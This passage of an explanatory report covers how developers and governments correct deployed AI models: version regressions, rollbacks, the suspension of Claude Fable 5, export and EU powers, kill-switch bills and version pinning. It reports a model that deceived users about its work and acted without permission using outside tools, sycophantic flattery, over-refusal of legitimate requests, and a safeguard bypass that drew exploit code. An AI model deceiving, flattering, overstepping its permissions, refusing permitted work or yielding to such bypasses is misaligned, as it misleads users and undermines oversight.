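| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average length of answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The 3.05-point fall on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental health situations, is probably not due to chance. The newer version's score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the older version's score has the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, less than half the fall.

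It is harder to say what users gained in return. Mixed, a website that covers AI, noted that OpenAI had published no comparative results on the reduction in flattery, according to Infobae. Suppose that the update prevents 20 cases of harmful flattery in every 100,000 conversations but adds 10 harmful factual errors. It makes the model safer overall only if a factual error does less than twice as much harm as a case of flattery. To know whether going back to the 7 October version would help, OpenAI would need both rates and would have to judge how serious each harm is.

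The company had other reasons to reduce flattery. On 14 October Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiding features that made ChatGPT extraordinarily obliging in order to keep people, including minors, on the platform for as long as possible.

OpenAI brought GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's paying users in late November, and it makes fewer factual errors and resists jailbreaks better, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. The company gave no date for the free plan, so free users may not get a better model soon. GPT-6.2 also has small regressions. It refuses slightly more legitimate requests in difficult cases, and it did a little worse than GPT-6 Sol on harmful prompts about extremism that combine text and images.

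### Regressions in both directions

An average score can also hide how much has changed between two versions. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured this by asking language models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and comparing the results with human grades. They tested successive versions in six model families with the same instructions, and counted a regression whenever the older version matched the human grade exactly and the newer one did not.

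Newer versions were not consistently better. One set of instructions asked the model for a grade directly, and another had it work through a list of questions about the passage first. When the researchers moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, accuracy on the 2019 data fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the list. Only a customer using the direct instructions would have wanted to go back to GPT-4o Mini.

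Even a clear improvement broke some things that had worked. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, was much more accurate than Llama 3 with the direct instructions, but 6.7% of judgements went from right to wrong. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 made 21.8% of them go from right to wrong. Combined with the accuracy figures, these rates give roughly the following result for every 1,000 judgements:

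| | Llama 3.1 right | Llama 3.1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 right** | 167 | 67 |
| **Llama 3 wrong** | 218 | 548 |

Yu and colleagues describe their rates as shares of the judgements that the first model got right, but their figures are consistent only if the rates are shares of all judgements. They report a regression rate of 28.0% for the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. GPT-4o Mini was right 56–60% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgements would lower accuracy by at most 17 points, but accuracy fell by at least 20. The table therefore treats the rates as shares of all judgements. On this reading, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost more than a quarter of the judgements that Llama 3 got right, and rolling back would lose more than half of those that Llama 3.1 gets right.

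The table also shows when going back would break more judgements than the upgrade did. The difference in accuracy between two versions is the number of judgements that only the newer one gets right, which going back would break, minus the number that only the older one gets right, which the upgrade broke. Going back therefore breaks more whenever the newer version is more accurate overall. With GPT-5 Mini and the direct instructions, the older version was more accurate. The upgrade broke 28% of judgements, and going back would have broken only about 7%.

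Smaller updates caused less disruption. With the direct instructions, 2.3% of judgements went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, compared with 4.8% between 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash. A more complicated task can make the same update more disruptive. With the list of questions, the rate between 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash was 11.5%.

Random variation doesn't explain these results, because accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points when the researchers ran the Gemini Flash models three times. The study is about grading search results, and a model's safety might change more or less between versions than its grading does. But a developer that rolls back a harmful model should expect some customers to report new faults, because the older version will get some things wrong that the newer one got right.

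### The Deployment Corrections framework

Switching versions is only one of the things a developer can do about a fault. In their 2023 framework, which borrows much from the way cybersecurity teams handle attacks, O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction:

- **Restrictions on users**, such as blocking particular people or groups.
- **Limits on frequency**, such as a maximum number of answers per hour.
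- **Restrictions on capabilities or features**, such as filtering the model's answers or shortening the amount of text it can work with.
- **Restrictions on use**, such as banning high-stakes applications.
- **Shutdown**, from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

The first four let a developer reduce the harm without withdrawing the model from everyone. With GPT-6 Luna, a developer could combine them with an older version, for example by keeping teenagers on the August model, which did better on emotional dependence, and giving adults the more accurate October one.

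The framework has four stages. During preparation, the company decides what would trigger a correction, decides who has the authority to order one, and arranges fallback options for its customers. During monitoring, it gathers data on how the model behaves and passes worrying cases to the people who can act. During execution, it applies the correction and notifies customers and regulators. During follow-up, it repairs the model, restores the service and learns from what happened.

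In an invented case, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send to its model each hour. This makes it practical to run AI agents, programs that use the model to work on their own for long periods. Despite having a team watching for incidents, the company learns from the press that an opposition group has been using these agents to destabilise a small country. It restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and spends several months identifying those responsible before lifting the limit again. Going back to an earlier version of the model would not have helped, because the weights never changed.

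O'Brien and colleagues also explain why a company might delay a correction. Pulling a model can damage the company's reputation, cost it money and create legal risks, and a less careful competitor may get ahead. They recommend that companies' contracts include the right to restrict a model, so that customers expect it, and that the industry agree on a common approach.

Most of what companies have announced since then concerns preparation and monitoring, including OpenAI's simulations, its commitment to block launches over a model's behaviour, and Anthropic's soak periods. Several large developers, including Anthropic, also signed an agreement with President Trump in September 2026 to police their own models. These measures make companies more likely to notice a fault, but they don't remove the commercial reasons for keeping a faulty model on sale.

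### Stopping a model before release

A company faces less of this pressure if it stops a model before customers start using it. In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by the Hong Kong newspaper am730 in *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more inclined to deceive and did not always tell users the truth about its work. Jain said it had also become worse about carrying out tasks without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services.

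Thanh Niên, citing AFP, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was nevertheless better than earlier models in some respects. Users might not have noticed the deception for some time, because people often rely on a model's own account of whether it has finished a task. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later. In the meantime, customers kept using GPT-6 Astra, which had strayed from its safety rules more often than its predecessors in AISI's tests. The delay protected customers from a model that had become worse in these two respects, but it did not fix GPT-6 Astra.

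Anthropic announced a broader pause on 30 November 2026. It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It has also moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the six-week delay as proactive and said no particular safety problem had caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risk from AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

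Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work and setting up computing systems that better protect its weights against theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a faulty model can do damage or influence the design of its successor before any customer has seen it. A rule that applies only at public release would come too late to prevent this. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants laws that require companies to assess the risks of models they use internally, and that require testing by government agencies or other independent organisations.

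In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a long critique of the essay, thezvi doubts that such measures are enough. He argues that by racing to build the most advanced models, Anthropic encourages other companies to race too, and he considers even its best safety practices woefully inadequate. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead over competitors, for its mission.

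Amodei said that the delays were costly, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The company had gone public only on 19 November, and its value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion, so other things may have influenced the price. The pause left Anthropic's existing models on sale. The commercial pressures that O'Brien and colleagues describe would be much stronger if a company had to withdraw a model that customers were already paying for.

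## Taking a model offline, by choice or by government order

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after release. The model, then Anthropic's most capable on general sale, came back nineteen days later with a new safety classifier. Anthropic has not reported any change to its weights.

### How a suspension works

To suspend a model, the developer closes access to it in its own apps, through its API and on partners' clouds. App users move to another model, usually a weaker one. Customers whose software names the suspended model may get errors until they change the name or somebody redirects the requests. Suspension suits faults that the developer can repair in the meantime without new training, which would produce a new version. Such repairs can be made outside the model, for example in the classifiers or the system prompt.

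Suspending a model can be quicker than rolling it back, because an older model that is still in service doesn't need to be loaded again. When Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Fable 5 was probably easier to suspend because it was only three days old. A developer with enough spare servers to absorb a fifth of its traffic at short notice can easily suspend a new model that handles a tenth of requests. If the model has been out for six months and handles 80%, the same developer has to load older weights onto the suspended model's servers, as in a rollback, and some users will have to wait.

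Companies have suspended models by choice, as xAI did when it switched off Grok's account on X. But a company that does so loses sales immediately, and the people it protects may not be its customers. Anthropic faced this choice on the morning of 12 June.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

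On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report by its researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and had written code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them.

At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to pull the model but failed. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained national security threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

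The shutdown took less than five hours from the order, compared with about 24 hours for OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. But more than a day had passed since Amazon's warning, roughly a third of the time Fable 5 had been on sale. If the danger had been as grave as the government believed, the time spent arguing over whether to act would have done far more harm than the time spent shutting the model down.

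The two sides describe that argument differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei told officials the bypass was narrow. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody objected. However, The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that Anthropic went ahead before the government had set up the security review President Trump ordered on 2 June.

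The order covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. An internet address gives a rough location, but an Indian engineer in Seattle and her American colleague may share one. When a request comes through another company's software, Anthropic may know nothing about the person who sent it.

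An order based on location is easier to obey. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT only there, and restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the June 2026 order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, although the Italian order had already led to a suspension within one country.

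Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were few and vetted. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. Customers of its cloud partners waited somewhat longer.

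### The new classifier and its cost

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

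That figure covers one technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a hundred blocked requests from one account would be easy to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate such attempts, a policy it says has hurt it with customers.

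The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this, but because attacks are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 used the forbidden technique, and the classifier caught 99% of those and wrongly blocked 0.5% of the rest, then out of a million requests it would stop 99 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests. About 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

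Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a bypass is more likely to reach one of these than something dangerous. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic believes the technique in Amazon's report reached only requests in the margin.

After the relaunch, some users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. The new classifier could explain the coding complaint, but the biology complaint is harder to attribute because Fable 5 had restricted some biology questions since its release. Programmers got back the same underlying model, but more of their work now went to a weaker one.

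### Whether the withdrawal made anyone safer

Withdrawing a model reduces misuse only to the extent that attackers can do more with it than with the best model they still have. Anthropic's tests suggest that, for the behaviour Amazon reported, they could do no more with Fable 5. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested (at least eight), including its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 that Friday night could have carried on with Opus 4.8, the model to which Anthropic's customers were falling back.

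Anthropic ran these tests itself and had reason to want this result. The tests show only that weaker models could produce what was in the report, and Amazon's researchers may not have found everything their technique could draw out of a much stronger model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models.

The government was worried about those capabilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the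 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the threat, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending their own software, and that the government's response was well out of proportion. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her.

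The open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, carries more weight on this point because nearly 150 security leaders signed it. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they wrote that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models could replicate the capability, and argued that the order harmed defenders, who use such models to find flaws before attackers do. Stamos said the order had set a precedent against using American models for defensive security research, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

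According to the law firm Steptoe, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, agreed with the Republican administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning. His concern was about the models in general, so it would apply even if the bypass was not serious.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own researchers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

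The public evidence favours Anthropic on the behaviour that Amazon reported, but it can't settle the wider question because the government has not published its case. Anthropic could also have protected people with a narrower measure while it built the classifier, by sending every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 for two weeks and leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. O'Brien and colleagues would class this as a restriction on capabilities, but an order about users' nationality did not allow it.

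Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They are how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score low on the first two. If Moussouris is right that ordinary questions were enough, it might score high on the last two. The proposal does not yet include a rule for combining the four scores, and the June dispute was largely about how to weigh these factors against each other.

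### The export-control order

American authorities have so far used two legal routes to make companies give up AI models. The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5, and the Federal Trade Commission has used deletion orders several times.

Export rules allow the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence to send something abroad. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This is why the order covered foreign nationals there.

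According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

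Even if the models are controlled technology, the government has to show that using one amounts to exporting it. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it many thousands of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the regulations do not treat the release of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it with great effort.

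Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling its legal framework plausible on its face. He considers the weights the clearest case of controlled technology, but says a control on the weights alone would affect only some of Anthropic's staff. Individual answers might also count if they contained information necessary to develop something the rules already control, such as tools for cyberattacks. To ban all foreign use on that basis, however, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. He also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough.

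Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that the Act requires, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that the models' output is informational material that the government may not control.

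Commerce conditionally withdrew the controls a week later. According to an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. It set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Customers whose products depended on Fable 5 had no part in the process (see *Pinned versions and retirement dates*).

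The order of 2 June had ruled out any mandatory licensing of AI models, but Spencer Fane argues that a company facing criminal penalties for ignoring a letter has little choice in practice. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a statute with a transparent process and a technical basis.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has a process for taking a model off the market, at least on paper. Article 93 covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Where necessary and appropriate, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in an official evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article sets no further condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

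Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The Act also gives providers a right to be heard, normally with at least 10 working days to respond, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had. The Commission can shorten the Act's response period in urgent cases.

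Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request to withdraw a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and no withdrawal under them is publicly known. Because the power covers the EU market, a developer could comply by blocking users by location, as OpenAI did in Italy.

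The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive purposes, such as software that screens job applicants. These products may run on a general-purpose model from another company. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform the businesses that distribute or use it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also takes the system away from businesses that already have it. The provider of a hosted system can do both by switching it off.

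National authorities can also order these steps. Under Article 79, they can give a company at most 15 working days to act, and then restrict or ban the system in their own country. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so Article 20 does not yet bind anyone.

If the fault lay in the underlying model, the maker of the recruitment software could meet its duty by switching to another model or an earlier snapshot. The faulty model would stay on the market for everyone else unless the Commission acted under Article 93.

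### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has made companies destroy models trained on data they obtained or used unlawfully. It reasons that a company should not keep the benefit of such data, and that the model is part of that benefit.

| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
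| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Collecting Facebook users' data by deception | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, a photo app | 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Certain photos and face data, and the models developed with users' photos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collecting children's data through a diet app without parents' consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
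| Edmodo, an education platform | 2023 | Collecting children's data without valid consent | Models and algorithms developed with that data |
| Ring, Amazon's camera company | 2023 | Allowing staff to view customers' private videos, and training algorithms on them without consent | Models and other products derived from the videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Using face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images and any algorithms developed with them |

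None of these cases involved a large language model, and only Rite Aid's was mainly about harm from the system's mistakes. The others concerned how the company had obtained or used its data, so a deletion order could apply to a model that works well.

An order to delete every model developed with certain data could also leave a developer with nothing to roll back to. Suppose a company trained five successive versions of a chatbot on children's messages that it had no right to use. Restoring any of the earlier versions would not satisfy the order, so the company would have to train again without the messages or go back to a model that predates their use. Suspending or retiring the models preserves their weights, which the order is meant to destroy.

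### Proposals for a shutdown power

No general US law yet requires developers to be able to withdraw a model. California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" and describe in writing the conditions for doing so.

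A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative of the model that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded (see *Open weights that have already been copied*). Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the resources that customers used to train or run such models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used for something risky. The law he signed in 2025 requires large developers to report certain safety incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

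In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom took up the idea again (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His executive order asked experts to consider a shutoff mechanism but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy compared the order unfavourably with the vetoed bill, which would have required safeguards before training began (UA.News, *Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*).

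The resulting recommendations appeared in November. They would let state officials order a halt when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift it when the danger passes, and investigate afterwards.

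Under such a rule, the government would have had to consider rerouting Fable 5's cybersecurity requests before switching the model off. The published evidence is one exploit demonstration, which Anthropic says weaker models could reproduce. That would fall well short of showing an imminent catastrophe, though the government may have had more evidence.

The proposal would also require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A demonstration would reveal problems that a written promise would not, such as a cloud partner that still serves the model or a fallback without enough servers. The proposal isn't binding unless legislators pass it, and they can introduce new bills from 7 December.

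A similar bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is before Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Five weeks before introducing the bill, Lieu had signed the letter asking Lutnick what legal authority he had to shut down Fable 5.

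## Pinned versions and retirement dates

Customers had no say in the suspension of Fable 5, but they have more control over ordinary updates, because they can pin a version.

### Aliases and dated snapshots

A program that uses a hosted model sends the model's name with every request. With GPT-4o, the customer chooses between an alias and a snapshot by leaving out or adding eleven characters:

```python
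# Alias: OpenAI decides which snapshot answers
client.responses.create(model="gpt-4o", input=question)

# Pinned: the snapshot of 20 November 2024 answers, until it shuts down
client.responses.create(model="gpt-4o-2024-11-20", input=question)
```

A date in the name is an unreliable guide, because each company names its models differently:

| Name | Company | What answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | OpenAI | Whichever snapshot OpenAI chooses |
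| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | OpenAI | One snapshot |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Anthropic | The newest snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Anthropic | One snapshot, despite the missing date |
| gemini-3.5-flash | Google | A stable model, which "usually" doesn't change |
| Names ending in "latest" | Google | The newest release of that kind of model |

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, customers commonly assume that a name like claude-sonnet-4-6 will always point to the newest version, as the older undated names did. Google changes the model behind a "latest" name with every new release and gives two weeks' notice by email.

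The same alias can also lead to different models on different clouds. In Claude Code, "opus" selects Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API but Opus 4.6, a model several releases older, on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Two colleagues with identical settings on different platforms could therefore both be right while disagreeing about whether an update had made the tool worse.

### What a pin holds constant

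Anthropic promises to keep a model's weights and configuration fixed, but this promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks each word. The company says that when customers notice a change in a previously stable model, the most likely cause is an update to this infrastructure.

Pinning a version did not protect customers from the faults of August 2025. Sonnet 4 had only one snapshot, so customers who had pinned it were as exposed to the routing error as everyone else. Classifiers can also change how a model responds while its name stays the same. When Fable 5 came back under the same name in July 2026, its new classifier blocked some harmless coding requests that had worked in June.

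API customers also write their own system prompt, so the word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026 could not affect a company that had pinned Opus 4.6 and wrote its own instructions. People who use a chatbot through its app don't control the prompt and usually don't control the snapshot either.

A provider can also redirect requests for a named version to another version. From 3 December 2026, Google sends requests for its video model Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash to version 1.2 and charges the newer version's price, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The customer's software keeps working, but the customer may not realise that a different model is handling the requests.

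### Bad updates avoided and corrections missed

A customer who pins a model version doesn't receive later updates, including those that fix faults. Suppose that over one year a provider releases one update that makes its model worse, which it reverses after 5 days, and another on 1 July that removes an old fault of the same severity. A customer on the alias has the faulty update for 5 days and is free of the old fault from 1 July. A customer who stays pinned all year avoids those 5 days but keeps the old fault for another 184. If the pinned customer tests the July version and adopts it after 14 days, the old fault lasts only those 14 extra days, but that is still longer than the 5 days avoided.

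That comparison depends on the provider reversing the bad update. If the update is better for most customers and worse for only one, the provider has no reason to reverse it, and the pin is that customer's only protection. The grading experiments with successive models showed that an upgrade can raise average accuracy and still make many previously correct answers wrong. So pinning is most useful against regressions in a customer's particular task, and least useful against faults that harm everyone, which the provider is likely to correct.

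A missed correction often harms people who did not choose the pinned version. If two API snapshots differed as much as ChatGPT's August and October 2025 versions did in answering people in distress, a counselling service that stayed on the older one would give its clients several times as many bad answers as it would with the newer one, and the clients would have no way of knowing.

Pinning also limits what a provider can correct. Rolling back an alias moves only the customers who use it, so customers who pinned the faulty snapshot stay on it until they change their code or the provider switches it off. If a tenth of a model's traffic comes from these customers and the provider gives them 60 days' notice, their exposure is 60 × 0.1 = 6 full-harm days, about twice the estimate for the whole GPT-4o episode of April 2025. OpenAI keeps the right to retire a model sooner for safety reasons, with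 as much notice as reasonably possible.

### How often developers leave the version open

Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, wrote a program that scans source code for five poor habits in calling language models, and ran it on 200 open-source projects. It found calls that did not pin a model version in 72 of them (36%). These calls produced 2,472 of the 6,337 warnings, more than any other habit and about 34 per affected project. The researchers attribute the high count to programmers repeating an alias, once adopted, everywhere their software calls the model.

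Chenail-Larcher and colleagues checked 23 of the warnings about unpinned calls by hand and confirmed 22, but they did not measure how many such calls the program missed. In their larger study of 692 projects, an extended version of the program found 71.8% of the bad habits present in a sample of files. The true share of projects with unpinned calls is therefore probably above 36%, though perhaps not by much, since the program is unlikely to miss all 34 calls in a typical affected project. In the larger study, 73.5% of projects had at least one of nine bad habits, many of which are unrelated to pinning.

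Both papers recommend naming a fixed snapshot, recording it with the results, and treating a version change like any other software change. The researchers expect this advice to remain useful because the major providers all distinguish aliases from snapshots. However, Anthropic's undated names make pinning harder to detect, since a scanner that looked only for a date would wrongly flag claude-sonnet-4-6 as unpinned.

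### Notice periods

Retiring a model version removes it permanently, even for users who pinned it. On the Claude API, requests to a retired model return an error. Anthropic has listed every retirement since 2024.

| Company | Minimum notice | What it has done recently |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | 184 days for a large group of models that it shut down on 23 October 2026; 92 days for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
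| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | 60 to 62 days in every notice since December 2025 |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews; for other models, an "earliest possible" date that it later replaces with an exact one | 63 days for its image model Imagen 4 |

OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is about half the notice it promises for generally available models, and its list of shutdowns gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. One poster on OpenAI's community forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it in the API (OpenAI, 2026).

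Anthropic gives the shortest retirement notice for established models, but it guarantees each new model a minimum life, which has been one year from release. For example, it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. The guarantee helps early adopters most, since a customer who adopts a model eleven months after its release may have to move to another within three months.

Google's dates are the hardest to plan around. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 24 June as the earliest shutdown date for Imagen 4. Nine days before then, Google announced that the shutdown would be on 17 August, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). The same June list gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. In September, Google said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would keep serving them until further notice, but only to customers already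 using them.

Customers don't always understand the notices they receive. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a company using a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini asked whether the undated alias would survive the shutdown. In August, OpenAI's list of retirements included only the snapshot, but by November it included both, so switching to the alias would not have helped the company.

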